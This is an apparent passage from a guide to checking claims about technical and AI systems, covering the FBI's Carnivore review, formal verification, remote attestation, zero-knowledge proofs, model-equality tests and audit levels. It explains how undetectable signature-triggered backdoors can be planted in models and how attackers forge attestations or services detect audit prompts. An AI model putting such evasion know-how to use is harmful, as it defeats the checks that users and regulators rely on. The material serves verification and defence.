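So the limit the FBI claimed depended on its procedures rather than on the machine. The procedures were fairly strict. Several people had to agree on the settings, technical agents rather than the investigators installed the equipment, and judges regularly checked what it had collected. The reviewers thought the risk of misuse was low while those controls lasted, but pointed out that the FBI could change them.

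Carnivore kept no record of what each operator did, which reviewers would need to check whether operators had followed the rules. Every operator logged in as "Administrator", with full control of the computer. Even if someone had switched logging on, any operator could have edited or deleted the logs or the intercepted data. The reviewers concluded that it was "impossible to trace the actions to specific individuals". Carnivore also stored its settings and the data in separate files, linked only by their names, so it might be hard to prove later which settings had produced a recording.

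The reviewers found one fault only because they both read the code and ran it. In addresses-only mode, Carnivore replaced each character of an email outside the addresses with an X. This hid the words but revealed the lengths of the subject line and the message, which may have been more than the law allowed. The source code contained instructions that should have removed this information, but they apparently never ran, and the reviewers couldn't work out why. Someone who had only read the code could easily have believed that Carnivore removed the lengths.

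The inspection also showed that the more extreme fears about Carnivore were unfounded. It couldn't block or alter anyone's communications, because it was connected through a one-way tap that let it receive traffic but not send any. It couldn't record everybody's email either, because at 25 megabits per second its removable disk would have filled in about 11 minutes.

Bellovin, Blaze and three other computer scientists, whom the Justice Department had consulted about what the Carnivore review should cover, criticised a draft of it in *Comments on the Carnivore System Technical Review* (2000). They praised the department's openness but found no sign of a systematic search for bugs, even very common ones, and said the analysis was too limited to show that Carnivore was correct or always stayed within the law. In the final report, the reviewers concede that they made no such search, and no automated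 search for hidden code. They reasoned that the FBI had little incentive to hide anything, because Carnivore's advertised functions already made unauthorised surveillance possible. That argument is sensible for deliberately hidden code, but it doesn't apply to accidental bugs.

The criticism weakens the reassuring findings much more than the alarming ones. Carnivore lacks an audit trail even if the reviewers overlooked many bugs, but their finding that it collects no more than it should depends on how thoroughly they looked. They also couldn't confirm that the program they tested, or the code they read, was what the FBI used in the field.

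### Proving a limit for every allowed input

Reading code works well for a short routine. For anything longer, an inspector may want *formal verification*. This means precisely stating a property, building a mathematical model of the program and whatever it runs on, and proving that the property holds in the model for every allowed input. A computer can then check each line of the proof, so an outsider does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

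Such proofs are possible for small neural networks. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. Its original design looks up advice in a table of precalculated scores that takes up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, which are the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or doing nothing. The drone follows the option with the lowest score.

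In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One is that "do nothing" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming towards the drone. They defined these conditions precisely as ranges of numbers. For example, the other aircraft had to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead.

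Here the model is the network's own arithmetic. Each network has 300 units, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The formula 2 × max(0, *x*) − *x*, which uses one such unit, gives *x* when *x* is positive and −*x* when it is negative, so it is Dijkstra's absolute value again, and two cases cover every possible number. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. The researchers' program searched for an input within the ranges that would make "do nothing" score lowest, ruling out huge groups of combinations at once. If the search ends without finding such an input, none exists.

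The property held for all 42 networks checked. Another property failed for one network, which was supposed to respond to an aircraft at a very different altitude by either repeating its earlier advice to turn weakly left or advising nothing. The program found an input for which the network did neither. Some other searches ran out of time.

Chatbots are harder to verify, partly because they are far larger, with billions of weights. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "explains how to make a nerve agent" as a range of numbers, the way "straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles.

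Proofs about ordinary software have recently come to require much less work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that its model Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude started from fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds a library millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and proved that no input can make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

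The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That covers far more than testing can, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. But the proofs don't cover an app that calls a library in a way the test program doesn't, or one that uses several threads at once. In some cases Claude had to patch a bug before it could complete the proof, so the proof doesn't apply to copies without the patch.

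The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof of the same general kind for an x86 program. Both projects worked on compiled programs, the form that a processor runs. As Leip points out, this means nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into that form.

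### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof may establish a different property from the one the developer claims. Even if someone had proved that Google's Street View software always discarded the content of encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, Google's claim to collect no content would still have been false, because the software collected content from unencrypted traffic. Similarly, a camera program that has been proved never to crash could still upload images of every face it records.

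Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model translate some of the company's code into mathematics, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't show whether the code is correct.

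It helps if someone other than the developer wrote the property. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to the published standard for the format. Anybody can read that standard, and it wasn't written to make this program look good. When the developer wrote the property, an outsider should compare it with the public claim word by word. This is manageable even if the proof runs to millions of lines, because a computer checks the proof.

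The mathematical model used in a proof can also differ from the real system. Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), used this rounding to construct images that fooled networks verifiers had certified as safe from such images. As with the robot's speed cap, the ACAS Xu proofs don't help if a sensor gives a wrong reading. They also cover only single pieces of advice, while a proof that two aircraft never collide would have to cover the movements of both through a series of turns.

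In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but not reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the phrase. An outsider should ask exactly which property was proved, for which inputs and version of the program, and under what assumptions.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, and sells this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proves that, under certain assumptions, the bank cannot discover the backdoor.

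They define a backdoor by means of a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input *x* and quickly produce a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite answer from the model. Call the honestly trained model *h* and the one with the backdoor *h̃*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

|Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible,

where *D* = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. In other words, the test is almost exactly as likely to accuse the honest model as the dishonest one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time does not explode as the model grows.

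In one of their two main results, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any model can contain a backdoor that people who can only send queries cannot detect. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. If nobody can forge signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography, then nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. An inspector who can read the model's workings might notice the signature check.

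The other result holds even against an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. The main one is random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws a large set of random numbers and then fits a simple model on top of them. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and runs the right program, and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption.

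No inspection method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. An auditor's report that no backdoor was found in the weights may be true and useful, but if the developer is dishonest, examining the finished model may not be enough to show that it has none.

Inspection can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns a trainer who intends to deceive and has the skill to do it. The theorem doesn't establish how common such trainers are. No one has proved that a backdoor in the networks behind today's chatbots can be hidden from someone who holds the weights, and clumsier backdoors are often detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by adding bad examples to the training data would probably fail their definition, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

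The dishonest trainer in the proof tampers with the random numbers, so an auditor could also supply those numbers and require the trainer to prove it used them. This would be expensive, and it doesn't work if the bank also relies on the company to decide how to train the model. Inspecting the numbers afterwards doesn't help, because the tampered ones look random. Adding random noise to each application before the model reads it can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

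A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how to do this when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. Few tasks that people give to chatbots are likely to meet this condition.

### Small enforcing components around large networks

It is often easier to put a simple enforcing component between the network and the world, and to verify that instead. Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot, and a separate guard with its own distance sensor brakes whenever something is too close ahead. The robot's top speed *v* is 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second. The guard takes *t* = 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by *a* = 2 metres per second every second. It then needs

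*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 0.17 + 0.69 = 0.86 metres

to stop. If the guard brakes at 0.9 metres, the robot will stop before it touches any stationary object in front of it. The calculation contains nothing about the network, so it holds whatever the network asks for, even if someone has planted a backdoor in it. It also survives every retraining, as long as the guard and the brakes stay the same.

The calculation assumes flat ground, though, among other things, and the claim about the invented Model B robot covered slopes of up to 8 per cent. Going down an 8 per cent slope, gravity works against the brakes, so the robot slows by only about 1.2 metres per second each second instead of 2. It then needs 1.3 metres to stop, and would still hit things even with the guard working exactly as designed.

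A guard may also monitor only one of the routes to the forbidden event. If a remote operator's commands go straight to the motors, the proof doesn't cover them. An inspector should list everything that can cause the event and check that each route passes through the guard. Carnivore's one-way tap guarded well against sending data, since the computer had no other connection to the provider's network, but it did nothing to prevent Carnivore from recording too much.

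A simple component can't detect some forbidden events. A bank could cap automatic loans at $10,000, and an inspector could verify the cap in minutes. The cap would limit the loss from each fraudulent application, but it wouldn't identify the small loans that the model should have refused.

This problem is severe for chatbots because whether an answer is dangerous depends on its meaning. A filter that blocks a list of chemical names is easy to verify, but a user can get round it by describing the chemicals in other words. A filter that recognises those descriptions has to be a trained model, with its own breach rate.

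## Showing that the system inspected is the system running

The reviewers who inspected Carnivore couldn't confirm that the program they tested was the one the FBI ran in the field. Someone who audits a chatbot has the same problem. The audit report describes one version, and a customer can't see which version they are using. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, say it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another. This can also happen by accident, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of an update that adds routine logging and records users' data, which researchers would have no way to detect.

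To check that the server is running the software the auditor inspected, an outsider needs a fingerprint of the inspected software, a fingerprint of the running software, and a good reason to believe that the second fingerprint is genuine.

### Comparing the inspected software with the running software

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one family of protected servers, AMD's chips use a method called SHA-384, which turns a file of any size into 384 bits. Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so an auditor can publish the hash without publishing the model.

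A hash can't show whether a change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake alters it as thoroughly as deleting a safeguard. It also covers only what the auditor hashed. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its weights, any filter in front of it, and its system prompt, which is the set of instructions the company adds to every conversation. If the auditor hashes only the weights, the company can remove the filter and the hash will still match.

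Servers run compiled programs, so an auditor who has read the source code must also check that the running program was compiled from it. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler writes the time into them. In a *reproducible build*, the developer has removed such differences, so anyone who compiles the source code gets a file with the same hash.

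According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware, or start-up software, for some of its protected cloud machines and signs the firmware's hashes. A customer can therefore check that a machine started with the firmware Google intended. But Google hasn't yet published the source code, so an outsider has to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does. The paper's author works at Ritual, a cryptocurrency company that uses this kind of hardware.

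Next the outsider needs the hash of the software on the server. The hash has to come from a component that the operator doesn't control, because a dishonest operator could program the server to reply with the hash from the audit report. One such component is a processor with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the sealed area's memory, blocks access from the rest of the machine, and hashes the software when it loads.

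The processor reports this hash by *remote attestation*. The customer's device sends the server a random number. The processor puts that number and the software's hash into a message and signs it with a secret key. As Bicakci (2026) explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the device then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the hash matches one it trusts, and that the random number is the one it just sent. Without the random number, an operator could record a message while the server was running the audited software, install different software, and replay the recording.

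The device must also confirm that its data goes to the machine it checked. The attestation message can include a public encryption key whose secret half exists only inside the sealed area, so only the attested software can read what the device sends. Tying the attestation to the connection is hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of adding attestation to encrypted web connections. An attacker could let a device check a genuine server and then divert the connection, so the device encrypted its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages was among those affected.

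Finally, the device needs a list of acceptable hashes. If a company could send each customer a private list, it could add the hash of spying software to one person's list and nobody else would know. A *transparency log* prevents this. It is a public record whose keeper can add entries but can't alter or remove them unnoticed. A typical log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes that last hash. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the keeper needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. People still have to compare their copies of the last hash, or the keeper could show them different logs.

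A company can still put bad software in the log. But then it has left a permanent public record of having done so.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Apple combined these steps in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024. Its servers run AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The company claims that nobody except the user can access the data in a request, "not even Apple".

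Apple describes the process roughly as follows. Before using a new version of the server software, Apple enters the hashes of all the software's code in a public log. The server's chip allows only code that Apple has signed to run, and nobody can add more code while the server is on. When an iPhone has a request to send, it receives a short list of available servers. It compares each server's attestation with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers whose hashes match can read it. The chosen server deletes the request after answering. Each time a server restarts, it makes a new random key for its disk and loses the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

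Apple also built the servers without remote login or general-purpose logging, which data centres normally rely on. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave the servers. An update could put the missing software back, but iPhones would stop sending data to the servers unless the new version's hash appeared in the log.

Enforcement here depends on a check that runs on the customer's own phone, where researchers can study it. Apple has published the source code for this check and several other parts of the system. But Apple writes the iPhone's software and could remove the check in an update, so someone has to keep inspecting the phone as well as the servers.

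Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that Apple released for outsiders in October 2024. Anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory can check the log's consistency, download the server software and run it. The Mac version differs slightly from the one on the servers because Apple had to adapt its core and the way it starts up. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for an attack that takes full control remotely. Unclaimed rewards are only mild evidence that the system is sound, because the public can't tell how hard anyone tried to win them.

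The delay in publishing the software is a weakness. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging its hash, or sooner if the related updates come out first. The hash alone doesn't reveal what the software does, so for up to three months iPhones could be sending data to software that independent researchers haven't had a chance to examine. If that software kept copies of requests, researchers could prove it later, but the copies would already exist.

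Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of a server and break its protections. To limit the damage, Apple routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. The requests carry nothing else that identifies the user. An attacker who broke into one server would get a small, random share of requests and couldn't pick out those of a particular politician or journalist.

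### Adding Google's data centres

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, so an outsider who relied on an attestation was trusting the same company that designed the chips, wrote the software, ran the servers and made the claim.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, using servers with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and a Google security chip called Titan. For any component that someone could use to steal user data, the attestation has to rest on at least two *roots of trust* from independent vendors. A root of trust is the part of a system, usually a key built into a chip, that others have to trust without proof. If an attacker steals the signing key of one vendor's chip and forges an attestation, the forgery should fail because the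 other vendor's chip won't confirm it.

Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service, to guard against someone adding a tampered machine. Apple alone approves the software, and says it will publish all of it for inspection, as it does for its own servers.

This is Apple's account of its own design. When Apple announced the extension, it said the protections would be "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview, so an outsider relying on the double check would have to confirm that it was in force on the day in question.

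### Which claims attestation can support

A valid attestation identifies the software or model that a machine loaded, but it doesn't show that the software or model behaves well. The attestation's value therefore depends on the claim being verified.

| Claim | What attestation could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not keep your requests" | Which software receives the request | Whether that software keeps or forwards anything, which someone has to find out by inspecting it |
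| "Our chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent" | That the model answering is the one an auditor tested | How often that model breaks the limit |
| "Search Party does not process human biometrics" | Which model scans the footage on a given server | Whether Ring also sends the footage to another server |
| "Control Room can halt any research job" | That an inference engine includes the permission check | Whether OpenAI has engines that nobody connected to Control Room |

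Attestation suits Apple's privacy claim well because the iPhone encrypts the request before sending it, and no other computer can read it on the way. Ring's cameras, by contrast, already send their footage to Amazon, so even a perfect attestation from one Amazon server would not show what the others were doing with the same video.

Bicakci gives an example where this limited kind of evidence would still be valuable. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications and keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to them. A rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used the wrong rules or changed the score afterwards. Under Bicakci's design, the sealed area signs a record containing the score, the time, and hashes of the application, the model and the rules. An appeal board can compare these with the approved versions without publishing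 the rules, but it still won't know whether the score was fair.

In this design, a program outside the sealed area converts each application to plain text and strips out hidden instructions to the model. The record includes hashes of the document before and after conversion, but the board would have to repeat the conversion to be sure the program didn't drop a paragraph that helped the applicant.

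### Tying a test result to the model that answers

Attestation can also link an audit to a customer's conversation. Schnabl and colleagues, who built the prototype for auditing a model inside a sealed area, designed three protocols for this.

In an optional first step, the developer loads its full model into a sealed area, which produces a compressed version that needs less memory. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions, and the statement goes into a transparency log.

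In the second, the auditor and the developer each check the sealed area's attestation before sending it anything. The auditor then sends the encrypted test program and questions, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall score. It then publishes a signed record of the score with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, so the developer can't later attach the score to another model.

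In the third protocol, which serves customers, a sealed area fetches the audit record from the log and compares the hash in it with the hash of the model the developer has just loaded. If they differ, the process stops. Otherwise the customer gets an answer with a signed record that identifies the model, the audit score, the question and the answer. If the model explains how to make a nerve agent after passing an audit that tested for this, the customer can take the record to a regulator, and the developer can't claim that a different version was responsible.

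Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a driverless car company could use such records in court to prove which model was driving when an accident happened. A signed hash would also have shown which software release was driving the Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin.

The optional first step weakens the scheme if the developer has only the compressed model tested and then gives customers the full one. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' own tests, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9 per cent. On a test of toxic language, 2.4 and 2.6 per cent of their answers, respectively, were toxic. An auditor would have to compare the two models on each limit that matters.

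The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's cloud. Each of the three tests used 500 prompts. The prototype's sealed area worked only with an ordinary processor, while companies normally run language models on GPUs, which are much faster. The speeds below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
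|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, sealed | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, unsealed | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, unsealed | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues write in their introduction that a sealed test costs 2.2 times as much as an unsealed test on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as one on a GPU. The first figure matches the table, which lists $5.80 for the sealed test and $2.61 for the ordinary processor. But 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's, and the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test.

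Most of that comes from using the wrong kind of chip. The seal itself slowed the model by only a tenth, though it doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a machine twice the size. The speed would still be a serious obstacle. Supporting a claim of fewer than one breach in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean answers. At 100 tokens each, they would cost only $174 on the sealed machine but take 19 days, compared with about four hours on the GPU.

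Schnabl and colleagues expected that sealed GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times, but warned in 2025 that sealing didn't work across several GPUs, which large models need. Apple's extension to Google's data centres suggests that sealed GPUs have since become practical for a large commercial service, though Apple gives no cost figures.

### Attacks by people who can touch the server

An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting such a key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They needed physical access and a device that sits between the server and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts.

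With the key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software, so an unprotected computer could pass for a sealed one. They also got past Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine message from a different computer as their own. AMD's chips were vulnerable too, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reported that the attack defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers.

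In 2025 KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that used a module costing less than 50 euros. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The attacker needs only one brief visit to the server and can do the rest through software. On Intel's chips, the researchers started a program of their choice and made its attestation show the hash of a legitimate program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) called it the first attack of this kind to tamper with an up-to-date version of Intel's system, where others had only read data from it.

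The chipmakers replied to TEE.fail that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" for the same reason. An update might not help anyway, because the weakness is in how the chips encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that it can't change that on existing processors.

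AMD has been more forthcoming about other flaws. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different attack that also required physical access. The company is also fixing a flaw that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), an operator who controlled a server's lowest-level software could use this flaw to make a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless one. That attack required an ordinary add-in card but no device on the memory. A customer's device should reject attestations from machines that lack the fix.

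The chipmakers have a reasonable case. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that nobody can install a device on a machine they can't reach, so servers in a well-guarded data centre are much safer. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the party that hosts the hardware among those the customer has to trust, and says the attacks confirm that this was the right choice.

De Meulemeester and colleagues object that companies sell this technology as protection even from the cloud provider. A provider's technicians can physically reach the servers, and anyone who handles the hardware before delivery can tamper with it. The attacks change little for a claim such as "hackers and other customers can't read your data". They do far more to undermine a claim that the company itself can't read the data, because the company, or a partner it pays, has physical access to the servers.

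*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a government seeking a customer's data is more likely to serve the cloud provider with a secret legal order than to smuggle a device past the guards. American agencies issued more than 11,000 such orders, called national security letters, in 2023. The provider also controls the firmware and the network around the sealed area.

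Forging an attestation in a guarded data centre would still take several people and leave traces, so a valid one remains useful evidence against carelessness and casual dishonesty. The evidence is stronger if the outsider also checks who holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept attestations only from particular processors known to be in secure places. This would stop someone from using a stolen key on a computer elsewhere, but not an insider at the approved location.

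Apple's list of Google hardware should help in a similar way. Apple's requirement for two roots of trust matters more now because the Google servers use the same Intel technology that TEE.fail and DDRop broke. But the double check works only if both signatures come from the same machine. The researchers got past Nvidia's attestation because nothing tied it to the computer that presented it.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a different kind of redundancy, running the same audit on several vendors' hardware. If the results disagree, something is wrong with at least one machine, so anyone who wants to fake a score has to break all of them. But this weakens secrecy, because each extra machine holds another copy of the model and the questions, and an attacker has to break only one to read them.

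These checks would not be enough against a government that runs its own servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is rated adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, which could subvert the attestation or lie about which model is running.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

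A *zero-knowledge proof* would let an outsider check, without trusting any hardware, that an answer came from a particular model. It proves mathematically that somebody did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed weights produce exactly that answer to the customer's question.

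Such a proof is useful only if checking it is much easier than running the model. An old shortcut for checking multiplication gives an idea of how that can be. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

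*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes about 3*n*² steps. With *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for neural networks build on shortcuts of this kind and add a way to keep the weights hidden.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed an input correctly, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (2025), by Tiancheng Xie and colleagues, reported 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take twelve and a half hours. The two teams used different hardware and measured different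 things, so the figures don't show which method is faster, but both are far too slow to use for every chatbot reply. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered the computation required prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

A company could feasibly prove that a small sample of its answers came from the inspected model. It would publish a hash of each answer as it was given, and an auditor would later pick some at random and demand proofs. If the company had used a different model for 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about three days on one machine. The company must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. It must also keep the questions, and this may conflict with a promise to delete them.

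The proofs usually apply to a slightly altered model, because they work with whole numbers and language models normally use fractions. The auditor should therefore test the altered model. A proof also doesn't protect the customer's privacy, since the company has to read the question to answer it. Checking Apple's claim that it can't see requests would still require sealed hardware.

### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

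Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both need the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outsider with an ordinary account can still test whether a service is running the model it advertises, if that model's weights are public.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a way to test whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, and any of them could save money by using a compressed version without telling customers. The tester sends the service a set of prompts, several times each, and runs the genuine weights on the same prompts. Language models' output is partly random, so even a service using the genuine weights won't give identical answers. The tester then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

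Let *k*(*x*, *y*) be a score for how similar two answers are. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the service, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the genuine model, the test estimates

average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the service runs the genuine model, its answers resemble that model's answers as much as they resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. The result is higher if the service runs a different model.

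The best version of the test caught a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had been running the models as released, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have led the test to flag one or two, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test doesn't show what the 11 had done. Some may have compressed the model, and others may have changed a setting that makes little difference to the limits a customer cares about.

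A service that uses another model for only some of its answers is much harder to catch. If it does so one time in ten, the quantity above shrinks to a hundredth, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers. Will Cai, Tianneng Shi and colleagues examined this tactic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), along with services that compress the model or try to recognise the test. They found that tests which use only the text of the answers are weak against subtle or changing substitutions. Tests work better when the service also reveals the probability the model gave to each word, but many services don't.

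For a model whose weights are secret, such as Claude or GPT-6, outsiders have no genuine copy to compare with the running system. An auditor who has tested the model can save its answers to a private set of prompts, then submit the same prompts through an ordinary account months later. Different answers would show that something had changed, and the auditor could ask the company what. The prompts should look like those of ordinary customers, because otherwise the company could recognize them and, as Volkswagen did, give the tester the approved version and everyone else another.

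A matching result is weaker evidence because the test can miss a small change. No feasible number of questions would reveal the signature-triggered backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

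## Choosing an auditor and reading the audit report

Most outsiders who want to know whether a system stays within its claimed limits will read an auditor's published report rather than compare a server's hashes with a public log or run 30,000 prompts themselves. They need to work out what the auditor checked directly, what it accepted on the company's word, and whether the company could have kept bad news out of the report.

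### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four *assurance levels*, based on how much confidence an audit supports and how much the auditor takes on the developer's word. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | A conclusion they could reach | Cost |
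|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | In three weeks of queries, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, safety cases, interviews in several departments | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | They got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this product | $1 million or more |
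| 3, high | Several years; the inside of every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, several teams working separately | That nobody has invented a completely new way round the checks | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even if it tried to evade it | Several million dollars a year |

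When a company quotes its auditor, an outsider should check that the quote keeps the auditor's caveats. A company might shorten the level 1 conclusion to "independent experts confirmed that our model can't help hackers". A level 1 audit can't support that claim, because a short test can miss abilities that take skill to draw out.

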